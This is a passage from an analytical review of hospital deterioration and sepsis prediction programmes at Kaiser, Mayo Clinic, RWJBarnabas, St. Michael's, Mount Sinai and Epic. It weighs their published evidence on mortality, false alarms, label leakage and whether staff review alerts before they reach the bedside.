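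### Patients who never reached a nurse

At the 8% threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 49% and gives one new alert a day for every 35 patients. About half of the patients who deteriorate therefore never trigger an alert, so better review by the remote nurses would not catch them.

Dummett and colleagues reported a sensitivity of only 25% at the same threshold. The later figure may be higher because the score now updates every hour instead of every six hours, or because one team counted scores and the other counted patients.

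Deaths in the 19-hospital study were similarly split. Based on the percentages that Escobar and colleagues give, about 5,600 occurred after the patient had reached the threshold, and about the same number occurred without the patient ever reaching it. Staff probably expected some of the unflagged deaths, because the model stops scoring patients who have chosen comfort care only. For the rest, Kaiser relied on the ward's usual ways of calling for help, which Dummett and colleagues say stayed in place throughout the pilot.

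### What the staffing costs

Paulson and colleagues report that the programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or about 44 a day across all 21 hospitals and two per hospital. Few hospitals would pay a nurse to monitor for about two alerts a day, but a shared team can cover all 21. Escobar and colleagues point to these economies of scale and warn that remote monitoring may not be feasible for many hospitals.

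The bedside response needs far more people. According to AHRQ, Kaiser decided that each hospital needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses, who have no regular patients. With a 40-hour week, that is exactly one nurse on duty at all times, and about 88 full-time posts across the 21 hospitals. AHRQ does not give the size of the remote team or the programme's cost in dollars.

### The rollout at 19 hospitals

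Kaiser introduced the programme at the 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. The three hospitals where the team expected the most deaths and other outcomes went first, in random order. Managers scheduled the other 16 by geography and by when the set-up teams were available, so the staggered rollout was not a randomised trial.

Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the threshold at a hospital with the programme (15,487 hospitalisations) with patients who reached it at a hospital still waiting (28,462). The second group also included patients from the year before the first hospital started. The team calculated scores for everyone from stored records, so they could identify patients who would have set off an alert had the system been running. (AHRQ's account describes the two pilot hospitals as the intervention group, but the main analysis left them out because they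 had used a different protocol.)

Within 30 days of an alert, 15.8% of patients died with the programme and 20.4% without it. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, diagnosis and severity of illness, for differences between hospitals, and for the trend over time. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

Other results for flagged patients also improved. With the programme, 17.7% spent time in intensive care, compared with 20.9% without it. Survivors stayed in hospital for an average of 6.5 days, compared with 7.2 without the programme.

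An alert programme can harm other patients by drawing staff away from them, so the team also looked at 504,889 hospitalisations in which the patient never reached the threshold.

| Adjusted result with the programme, compared with without it | Flagged patients | Unflagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Risk of intensive care admission within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |
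| Chance of being alive, out of hospital and not readmitted at 30 days | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) |
| Rate of leaving hospital (above 1 means shorter stays) | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |

(The 30 days run from the first alert for flagged patients and from admission for the others.)

Escobar and colleagues conclude that unflagged patients did no worse. Deaths among them, the most important outcome to check, did not rise. But they took slightly longer to leave hospital, which might be a small sign that staff attention was diverted from them.

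The risk of intensive care admission fell by 9% among flagged patients, but it also fell by 6% among unflagged patients, for whom no alert went out. Rapid response nurses, now on duty around the clock, may have helped the unflagged patients too, or Kaiser's hospitals may have been changing their use of intensive care for other reasons. Either way, the alerts may explain only a small part of the 9% fall. The difference between the groups was much clearer for deaths, which fell by 16% among flagged patients and showed no clear change among the others.

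The first four hospitals to start the programme account for 60% of the hospitalisations under it, while the last contributed only 71. Escobar and colleagues report that the estimated effects on deaths varied little between hospitals. However, the hospitals that started late provide little evidence about whether the benefit lasts.

The paper reports the result as 520 deaths avoided per year, with a confidence interval from 209 to 831. This estimate appears to assume that the programme was running in all 19 hospitals. For the hospitalisations that had the programme, the estimated reduction of 3.8 percentage points amounts to about 590 deaths avoided over the whole rollout.

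### Four changes at once

Each hospital received the model, the remote nurse's check, dedicated rapid response staff and the palliative care pathway together, so **the study cannot show how much any one of them contributed**. Escobar and colleagues accept that they cannot determine the exact causes of the improvement. The 16% reduction could have come almost entirely from having a skilled nurse available at all hours who had no other patients. The reduction could also have been larger without the remote check, if that check delayed the response or stopped true alerts.

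The comparison counted every flagged patient at a hospital with the programme, including any whose alert a remote nurse closed. This is the fair way to judge the programme as a whole, but if nurses closed some alerts wrongly, the average includes any resulting deaths without identifying them.

Records of patients' care were inconclusive. The team found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often patients changed their wishes about resuscitation. Patients in the programme were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care. Deaths in hospital fell from 14.4% to 9.8%, and deaths within 30 days of an alert, which include those after discharge, fell by the same 4.6 percentage points, so there was no sign that more palliative care had just moved deaths from hospital to home.

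Escobar and colleagues saw so little change in treatment that they could not rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture as the explanation. They also describe a smaller but more rigorous randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, which compared patients whose alerts reached clinicians with patients whose alerts did not. Stays were shorter when clinicians got the alerts, but intensive care admissions and hospital deaths did not change.

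The two pilot hospitals had no remote nurses, but comparing them with the 19 hospitals would not isolate the effect of the remote check, because the pilot score was also updated less often and ward staff could see it. A programme in New Jersey had no check before alerts reached staff, but any difference between its results and Kaiser's could also come from other differences between the two programmes.

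Later publications have not filled this gap. *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management*, a systematic review, includes a paper by Martinez and colleagues on all 21 hospitals, with 11,723 cases and controls, and classes it as a quality improvement project. AHRQ cites the same paper for the compliance figure of over 90%. The Joint Commission's *Eisenberg Award Recipients* honours the programme and credits it with saving between 550 and 3,020 lives over four years. Even if that estimate is right, it applies to the whole programme, not to the nurses' review alone.

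### A randomised trial with a screener at Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic, in Rochester, Minnesota, ran a randomised trial of another programme in which a person screens a model's list of patients. The model estimated which hospital patients might need palliative care, so the trial provides little evidence about sudden deterioration, but it had a stronger design than Kaiser's rollout.

*Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* (Wilson, Philpot and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a stepped-wedge trial in 12 nursing units at two hospitals. Software called Control Tower scored every inpatient from 0 to 100 and ranked them. On weekdays, an operator removed patients who did not qualify, such as those already under palliative care or about to go home, and emailed the top 12 to the palliative care team. The team chose 12 because that was about as many as it could consider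 in a day.

A palliative care clinician then assessed each of the 12 patients and recorded whether they agreed with the model. If the clinician agreed and the patient was in a unit that had started the programme, the palliative care team suggested that the doctors in charge refer the patient. Doctors in units that had not yet started were told nothing and could refer patients as usual.

The operator mainly applied rules and kept the list to a fixed length, while the palliative care clinician made the clinical judgment. Both did their work before the suggestion to the patient's doctors, the step that differed between the groups. The trial therefore compared the whole process with usual care and did not test the screening by itself.

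*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) reports a trial that ran from August 2019 to November 2020, with 1,717 patients in the analysis. Patients in the programme had palliative care consultations at a rate 44% higher than the others (rate ratio 1.44, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.92). This is good evidence that a screened suggestion changes what doctors do, but weaker evidence that patients benefit, because a programme that recommends consultations would be expected to produce more of them.

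The odds of returning to hospital were 25% lower within 60 days and 28% lower within 90 days. These findings are exploratory, according to the paper's abstract. The protocol listed readmission within 30 days as a planned measure, but the abstract does not include that result. The analysis also left out a third of the 2,544 randomised patients, which could have made the groups less alike.

*Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* (Heinzen, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar approach that Mayo tried in primary care, with 42 care teams starting in a random order. Each week, palliative care specialists reviewed the patients the model ranked highest. This time we know how many cases they passed, which was 273 of 1,512 (18%).

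The specialists sometimes stopped a case for reasons other than the model being wrong about the patient. They could postpone it for a week if the patient was in hospital, or for 90 days if someone had recently discussed the patient's goals or the symptoms were already under control. Counting every stopped case as a false alarm would make the model look worse than it was.

Doctors received messages about 142 patients whom the specialists had approved. They ordered a consultation for 72 of these patients, and 37 had completed one by the end of the pilot. The most common reason doctors gave for not making a referral was that the patient did not want one.

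## Toronto and New Jersey: alerts sent straight to the clinical team

At Kaiser, a remote nurse reads the patient's record before anyone at the hospital is told about an alert. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey and St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, the software sends alerts straight to staff who can go to the bedside, and they review the alert by checking the patient in person. Deaths fell after both programmes started, but other things changed at about the same time in both cases.

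### The New Jersey programme

RWJBarnabas uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that comes with Epic's electronic record system. Edelson and colleagues put Epic's share of US acute care beds at 48% in 2022, so many hospitals could copy the programme.

*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes software that recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. Scores below 30 are green, scores from 30 to 59 are yellow, and scores of 60 or higher are red. When a patient's score turns red, the software notifies the rapid response team on duty through their mobile devices. It does not send the notification if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has set off a rapid response or sepsis alert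 in the past six hours.

These rules do part of a remote nurse's job by removing alerts about patients who already have the attention they need. They take no staff time, but they can't detect from the notes that a surgeon has already found a harmless cause. Like a human reviewer, they can also suppress true alerts. If a patient gets worse for a new reason two hours after a sepsis alert, the index won't notify the team until the six hours are up. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes a similar rule for its own deterioration model, which pages staff about a patient and then sends no more pages about them for six hours.

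RWJBarnabas began checking the index at its main hospital in February 2023. It found the alerts too sensitive and adjusted them before settling on the three colours, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review. It then trained clinicians and quickly extended the programme to ten more hospitals.

Nahass and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026, and RWJBarnabas Health (2026) summarises them in its announcement of the study. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at the 11 hospitals. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risk. Rapid response teams were active in 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

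The 18% that Pennic presents as a cut in mortality is a fall in the odds of death, which overstates the fall in deaths when deaths are this common. A 23.1% risk of death equals odds of 0.30. Reducing those odds by 18% gives 0.25, or a risk of about 19.8%. The adjusted result is therefore roughly 14% fewer deaths, or 3.3 fewer per 100 high-risk patients. The unadjusted fall was 4.5 per 100, so differences between the earlier and later patients seem to explain about a quarter of it.

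### Other reasons deaths may have fallen

The hospitals changed more than their alerts. RWJBarnabas's researchers think the benefit probably came from a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and notifications to the team. Andy Anderson, the system's chief medical and quality officer and a co-author, told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that the programme also showed the need to organise rapid response teams in a standard way and have a full team available at all hours. A hospital that previously had no full team at night might have saved lives by adding one, even without a prediction score.

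RWJBarnabas was also finishing its move to Epic's record system, which was due for completion in October 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Staff at some hospitals may still have been getting used to the new system during the study, which could have improved or worsened care.

The group of high-risk patients could have changed too. Staff watching for red scores may measure vital signs more often, and each extra reading is another chance for the score to rise briefly above 60. Patients who enter the group this way would be less ill than the rest, so the group's death rate would fall even if the programme saved nobody. Adjusting for risk reduces this problem but may not remove it.

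Patients whose scores peaked just below 60 could help test these explanations. They were treated in the same hospitals by the same newly organised teams, with the same training, but their scores never triggered a notification. If their deaths fell by a similar proportion, the notifications would be an unlikely cause. If their deaths did not change, the case for the notifications would be much stronger, though not conclusive, because staff could also see yellow scores and act on them. RWJBarnabas Health's announcement gives no death rate for this group, so readers can't tell how much of the 18% fall came from the notifications and how much from a general improvement in care.

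A Stanford study of the same index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), covers 9,938 patients at one hospital in 2021 and 2022. When a patient's score crossed a threshold, which Edelson and colleagues give as 65, nurses and physicians received an alert and had an agreed way of responding together. The study compared patients just below and just above the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity design. A patient who peaks at 64 is much like one who peaks at 66, but only the second sets off an alert. Patients' age and illness should change gradually across the threshold, so a sudden jump in outcomes there probably comes from the alert and the response.

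At Stanford, exposure to the alert and response lowered the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that alerts from this index can change outcomes for patients near the threshold. But it is weak evidence about deaths in New Jersey, because *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* treats a rapid response call as a bad outcome. The New Jersey alerts were designed to bring the rapid response team to the patient, so the rise in team activations there would have counted as harm on Stanford's measure.

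### A weaker score than NEWS

Edelson and colleagues compared six warning scores at Yale's hospitals and found that eCART, a gradient-boosting model like Duke's, performed best. The Epic index came fifth, behind the much simpler NEWS.

| Results at seven Yale hospitals | Epic index | NEWS | eCART |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for deterioration within 24 hours | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| PPV at the lower threshold (sensitivity about 51%) | 6.3% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
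| False alarms per true alarm at the lower threshold | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged at the higher threshold | 54% | 67% | 76% |
| Share of all patients flagged at the higher threshold | 10.5% | 14.2% | 12.9% |
| Median warning at the higher threshold | 1 hour | 8 hours | 11 hours |

(The lower thresholds are 41 for the Epic index, 5 for NEWS and 94 for eCART. The higher ones are 54, 7 and 97. The PPVs and false alarms count scores, while the shares flagged count hospital stays.)

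Two of the researchers hold a patent on eCART and receive royalties, and one also has a stake in the company AgileMD. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the Epic index. Staff could see its scores during the study, and at four of the seven hospitals rapid response nurses received mobile alerts. An alert that led staff to prevent a deterioration could have counted as a false alarm. The team calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards, so neither had this disadvantage. But results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which suggests the effect was small.

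Other hospitals have had different results. Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier studies of the index, which appeared to do better than NEWS in two of them. One of those two studies counted calls to the rapid response team as deteriorations. Staff who saw a high Epic score may have called the team because of it, which would make the index look more accurate than it was.

### How a mediocre score could still help

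The AUC measures how well a score ranks all patients, but the New Jersey programme acts only on the highest scores. Before the programme, nearly one in four patients who reached a score of 60 died in hospital, yet about three quarters of the stays in this group had no rapid response activation. Even a mediocre score can find patients this sick, and a prompt visit from the rapid response team might help some of them. Improving the response may therefore have mattered more than improving the prediction.

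The alert may also have helped without telling staff anything new. A nurse who is already worried about a patient may hesitate to call the team, and an automatic alert notifies them without her having to call. Edelson and colleagues note that nobody knows how often these scores identify patients whose decline clinicians haven't already noticed. If staff are already worried about most of the patients flagged, getting someone to the bedside matters more than predicting decline better than the staff do.

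A better score could still have flagged more patients. In the Yale data, the Epic index flagged 54% of deteriorating patients at a threshold of 54 and only 30% at 65. New Jersey's threshold is between the two. If the index performs similarly there, roughly half or more of the patients who deteriorate never trigger a red alert, so improving the response to red alerts would not help them.

### CHARTWatch in Toronto

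St. Michael's Hospital introduced CHARTWatch on its general medicine wards between August and October 2020. The deployed model used about 100 items from the patient record to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 48 hours. It ran silently for nine months before the launch.

Ward physicians get a text page when a patient moves into the highest of three risk groups, but no repeat page if the patient stays there. Charge nurses, who run each shift, receive the predictions at set times so they can consider risk when assigning nurses to patients. A written pathway sets out what physicians and nurses should do for a high-risk patient and how quickly, but leaves room for their judgment. They can also call a critical care response team, made up of an intensive care physician, an intensive care nurse and a respiratory therapist.

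The team launched the system with two groups of physicians, extended it to all five the next month, and then added nurses and the palliative care team. Each group of physicians cares for 15 to 20 patients and usually gets no more than two pages a day.

Verma and colleagues reported the results in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2024. They compared 9,626 patients from before the launch with 4,023 from after it. Deaths among patients who were not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. After adjustment, the risk was 26% lower (relative risk 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00).

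The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in deaths to no reduction. It is this wide because deaths were rare, with only about 64 in the later group. The hospital's team had originally aimed for a 10% reduction, which it considered achievable given other studies of warning systems. The observed reduction was more than twice as large and was based on few deaths, so it may well be an overestimate.

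The researchers also looked at specialist medical wards in the same hospital that did not have CHARTWatch, where deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. These wards are a useful check on the before-and-after result because the system went live during the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed who came to hospital and how staff cared for them. The comparison is imperfect, since patients on the specialist wards have different illnesses. When the researchers compared the changes on the two sets of wards, the estimate still favoured CHARTWatch but was compatible with no effect.

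### Alerts switched on and off at Mount Sinai

Mount Sinai Hospital in New York compared wards over the same period, which avoids the problem of hospitals changing over time. Its machine-learning model produced alerts on every ward in the trial, but the researchers withheld them from staff on some wards. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that patients on those wards still got urgent help from the rapid response team if they met the standard criteria for deterioration. The trial therefore tested whether the alerts improved on the existing system for catching deterioration.

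Patients on the wards with alerts were more likely to get drugs that support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days. David Reich, the senior author and the hospital's president, concludes that such alerts can substantially improve outcomes. But the trial did not assign the wards at random, so better staffing or less sick patients on some wards could also have contributed to these differences.

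The extra drugs at Mount Sinai suggest that the alerts changed treatment. Edelson and colleagues describe a study of an earlier version of eCART in which deaths fell, staff moved more patients to intensive care and moved them sooner, and nurses rechecked vital signs more often. In New Jersey, the response teams saw more patients, but Kaiser's researchers found no clear change in treatment. Evidence that care changed makes it easier to believe that a programme caused the fall in deaths, though it doesn't show which part of the programme was responsible.

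### Errors that nobody at the bedside can see

A clinician can tell whether a flagged patient is ill by examining them, but a systematic error in the scores is much harder to notice. Errors that make scores too low are especially hard to catch because the affected patients never trigger an alert.

The Toronto team found one such error during silent running. The software was reading "Na", the chemical symbol for sodium, as "NA", a code for missing data, so it treated patients' sodium results as missing and made less accurate predictions. A physician called to see a patient would have found the sodium result in the record and had no reason to suspect that the model had not used it.

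A model can also work less well for some groups of patients. Before the launch, the Toronto team compared the model's performance across age and sex and found no bias. They had too little data on other social characteristics to check many of the groups a hospital might worry about. Ward staff could not have filled this gap by reviewing alerts, because a physician who responds to a few alerts a week sees too few patients to compare groups. To find a difference, someone has to collect the outcomes of all patients, including those without alerts, and calculate sensitivity and PPV for each group.

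In the Yale data, the Epic index had an AUC of 0.86 at one hospital and 0.73 at another, where patients were older and went to intensive care more often. NEWS also did worse at the second hospital, but its AUC fell less, from 0.87 to 0.78. Response nurses at the second hospital might have noticed many false alarms, but they could not have learned from the alerts alone how poorly the index ranked their patients.

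### The work behind each death averted

The published figures allow a rough comparison of how many patients each programme flagged for every death it may have prevented. In New Jersey, deaths fell by 3.3 to 4.5 per 100 high-risk patients, which would mean one death prevented for every 22 to 30 of these patients.

Toronto's figures are per admission, so converting them to flagged patients per death averted requires an estimate of how many patients were flagged. In the 2019 comparison with clinicians' predictions, the model flagged about 11% of patients at some point in their stay. If CHARTWatch flagged the same share, one death averted per 200 admissions would mean one per about 23 flagged patients. Subtracting the smaller fall in mortality on the specialist wards raises that to about 38.

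| Programme | Who sees the alert first | Estimated fall in deaths | Flagged patients per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | 3.3 to 4.5 per 100 flagged | 22 to 30 |
| St. Michael's | Ward physicians and charge nurses | 0.3 to 0.5 per 100 admitted | 23 to 38 |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse | 3.8 per 100 flagged | 26 |

These estimates assume that each programme caused the whole fall in deaths. The Toronto figure could be far higher, because that study's results were also consistent with no effect. The studies also counted different deaths: all deaths in hospital, deaths outside palliative care, and deaths within 30 days. The figures are similar but too uncertain to show that the programmes are equally efficient.

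In New Jersey, response team activations also rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, which is about 12 more per 100 high-risk stays, or roughly three or four for each death averted. The extra visits alone are unlikely to have saved that many lives. The team may also have seen some patients sooner than it otherwise would have, and some of the benefit probably came from the other changes.

**Even with the programme, more than six in ten high-risk stays had no rapid response activation.** Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the system as activating the team automatically, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The suppression rules explain some of the missing activations, and staff may not have recorded every visit as an activation. Team members may also have checked the record or phoned the ward after a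 notification and decided not to go. If so, they were screening alerts without a set procedure or a record of which ones they dismissed.

No one screens the alerts first, so the clinicians who receive them also have to handle the false alarms. In New Jersey, this falls to the rapid response team, and a patient elsewhere who needs the team may have to wait. In Toronto, it falls to physicians and nurses who have their own patients to look after. Toronto's limit of two false alarms for every true one reduces this work, but it also means that around half of the events are missed. Kaiser's remote nurses take on some of this work, but Kaiser also pays for response nurses at every hospital.

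Kaiser found no rise in deaths among unflagged patients. RWJBarnabas Health's announcement reports results only for the high-risk group, so it can't rule out harm to other patients.

### Could hospitals skip the prior check?

The New Jersey and Toronto results show that deaths can fall without clinicians reviewing alerts first, but that review may still be necessary. No study has compared reviewed and unreviewed alerts using the same model, threshold and response. Kaiser, where alerts are reviewed first, differs from RWJBarnabas in all three.

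Their thresholds also selected different patients. Among flagged patients without the programme, 23.1% died in hospital in New Jersey, compared with 14.4% at Kaiser. New Jersey's high threshold had already excluded some patients a reviewer might have screened out, so its response team saw a sicker group and more of its visits were likely to be worthwhile.

Whether to send alerts straight to the bedside or have someone check them first also depends on how much warning they give. At a threshold of 54, the Epic index gave Yale's staff a median of one hour's warning, and a nurse who took half an hour to check the record and call the hospital would use up half of that. Sending alerts straight to the bedside therefore makes more sense at this threshold than at 41, where the median warning was 31 hours but there were about 15 false alarms for every true one. With that much warning, someone would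 have time to check the record first, and the false alarms give them far more reason to do so.

A hospital that already sends alerts directly to the clinical team could study nurse review without delaying any alerts. A nurse would read the patient's record for each alert and note whether they would have passed it on, while the response team went to the bedside as usual. The hospital could then count how many visits the nurse would have prevented, and how many of the patients seen in those visits needed urgent treatment when the team arrived or deteriorated later.

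## The Epic Sepsis Model: what clinicians could and could not correct

Epic, which makes the deterioration index that RWJBarnabas uses, also supplies hospitals with a sepsis model. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the body's own organs, is hard to recognise early. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes its early signs as often nonspecific and easy to confuse with other kinds of deterioration.

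The definition of sepsis also affects which patients count as having it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. They counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 (the usual definition in research), 3,881 under a definition designed for public health surveillance, and 2,366 under one based on a government measure of hospital quality. Whether an alert counts as correct can therefore depend on which definition a study uses.

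A model also has little time to predict sepsis before it begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that 72% of cases at three other hospitals in the Boston area began in the first 12 hours of the stay.

### The 2021 validation in Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, like Kaiser's, and gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

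Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's academic health system and got an AUC of 0.63. They counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, which gave these results:

| Hospitalisations (some counts worked out from the paper's figures) | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
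|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Sepsis was present in 12% of flagged patients, so a clinician would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

Most of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught were already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. If clinicians had missed those 183 cases, the hospital would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one. But late antibiotics are only a rough sign of a missed case, since a team may suspect sepsis and still be slow to treat it.

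Epic drew the opposite conclusion from the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. In a reply that TechTarget printed, a spokesperson said that clinicians recognise many septic patients themselves and that the model is meant to find the harder ones. Finding those 183 could be a success, given how deadly sepsis is, but only if the alerts would have led to earlier treatment, which a study of past records can't show.

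The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes alone and was too imprecise to be useful to a hospital.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

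### What review could do about each kind of error

Over the 319 days of the Michigan study, the model flagged an average of about 22 new patients a day, 19 of whom did not have sepsis. If a clinician took ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, that would add up to about three hours of clinician time a day.

Another five patients a day had sepsis but no alert. Even a reviewer who dismissed all 19 false alarms and confirmed all three true ones would have had no prompt to look at these five. They would have depended on the staff treating them to notice the sepsis without the model's help.

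Staff who took the lack of an alert as a good sign would have been mistaken. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all hospitalisations and 5.4% of those without an alert, a difference of only about one percentage point. Wong, Otles and colleagues did not measure whether the lack of an alert reassured anyone, but automation bias makes this a reasonable worry, especially if staff think of the model as a screening test.

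Hospitals are also likely to hear much more about false alarms than about missed patients. A nurse who responds to 19 false alarms will complain. When a patient without an alert turns out to have sepsis, the staff may never check the model's score. A hospital that responds only to complaints will tend to raise its alert threshold and miss more cases.

### How clinicians' suspicion gets into the score

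Many of the model's correct alerts came after clinicians had begun to act. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of four signs that a clinician suspected sepsis came before the patient met the formal criteria. The signs were antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen).

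The team then took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, and moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same percentage as among all patients, so an alert at that stage gave clinicians no useful information about who had it.

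Clinicians' own orders can raise the score. Suppose a doctor is worried about a feverish patient and orders antibiotics. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so the score may cross the alert threshold when the software recalculates it within 20 minutes. The doctor then gets an alert about a patient she is already treating. Researchers call this label leakage. It makes the model look accurate in a study, because patients who get antibiotics for suspected sepsis often do have it.

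Leakage also undermines the review. Suppose 30% of the patients a doctor suspects of having sepsis have it. An independent alert that is three times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without would raise the chance of sepsis to 56%. But if the alert goes out only because of the doctor's order, it goes out for her mistaken suspicions as well as her correct ones, and the chance stays at 30%. If she treats the alert as a second opinion, she becomes more confident without having learned anything. A hospital that measured how often doctors agreed with the alerts would get a high figure, because the alerts follow the doctors' own suspicions.

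The AUC of 0.47 probably makes the model look a little worse than it was. Doctors order fluids and lactate tests for other reasons too, so the earliest cut-off sometimes came before anyone suspected sepsis. The model also had less information at that point. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours, which gave some of them many more chances to reach a high score. The 0.87 is still not a fair measure of the model, because it includes scores from after the diagnosis.

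### What clinicians at Penn made of their alerts

If alerts mostly repeat what the team already suspects, they should rarely change what it does. In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) surveyed staff at the University of Pennsylvania about sepsis alerts from Penn's own model, Early Warning System 2.0, which had been running for five months.

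Going by the published figures, these alerts were much more informative than Epic's. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract on the survey, reports a positive likelihood ratio of 13, meaning that an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by 13. The ratio calculated for the first Epic model at Michigan is about 1.9.

Even so, only 30% of nurses and 9% of providers (physicians and advanced practitioners) said the alert had changed how they managed the patient. Six hours after the alert, 42% of nurses and 16% of providers thought it had been helpful. Ginestra and colleagues describe clinicians' perceptions of the alert as poor overall.

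These answers fit the leakage explanation but don't prove it. Providers may have learned of a risk from an alert and disbelieved it, or judged that the patient needed nothing more. Nurses may have found the alerts more useful because they had not placed the orders themselves, or because an alert gave them a reason to call a doctor. An alert system could be worth having even if it changed care in only one case in eleven, provided those patients had untreated sepsis. We can't determine whether they did from a survey of opinions.

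### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, like the Duke model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 still had the first. The 2021 results therefore still matter to many hospitals.

These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new version on 227,091 emergency and inpatient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers used the threshold at each one that gave 60% sensitivity.

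| Second version, with sensitivity set at 60% | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, true alerts | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
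| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed (own calculation) | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The second row shows the most important improvement. "Acted" means ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Excluding scores made after that point barely lowered the AUC, so the new version can flag patients before their doctors show any sign of suspecting sepsis, which the old version mostly failed to do at Michigan.

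Leakage has not gone away entirely, as the inputs still include medicines and procedures. At Mass General Brigham, where the model ran silently, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order. The AUC did not fall when they used only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics. A different accuracy measure, which depends more on false alarms, rose in the lactate test, so the evidence is mixed.

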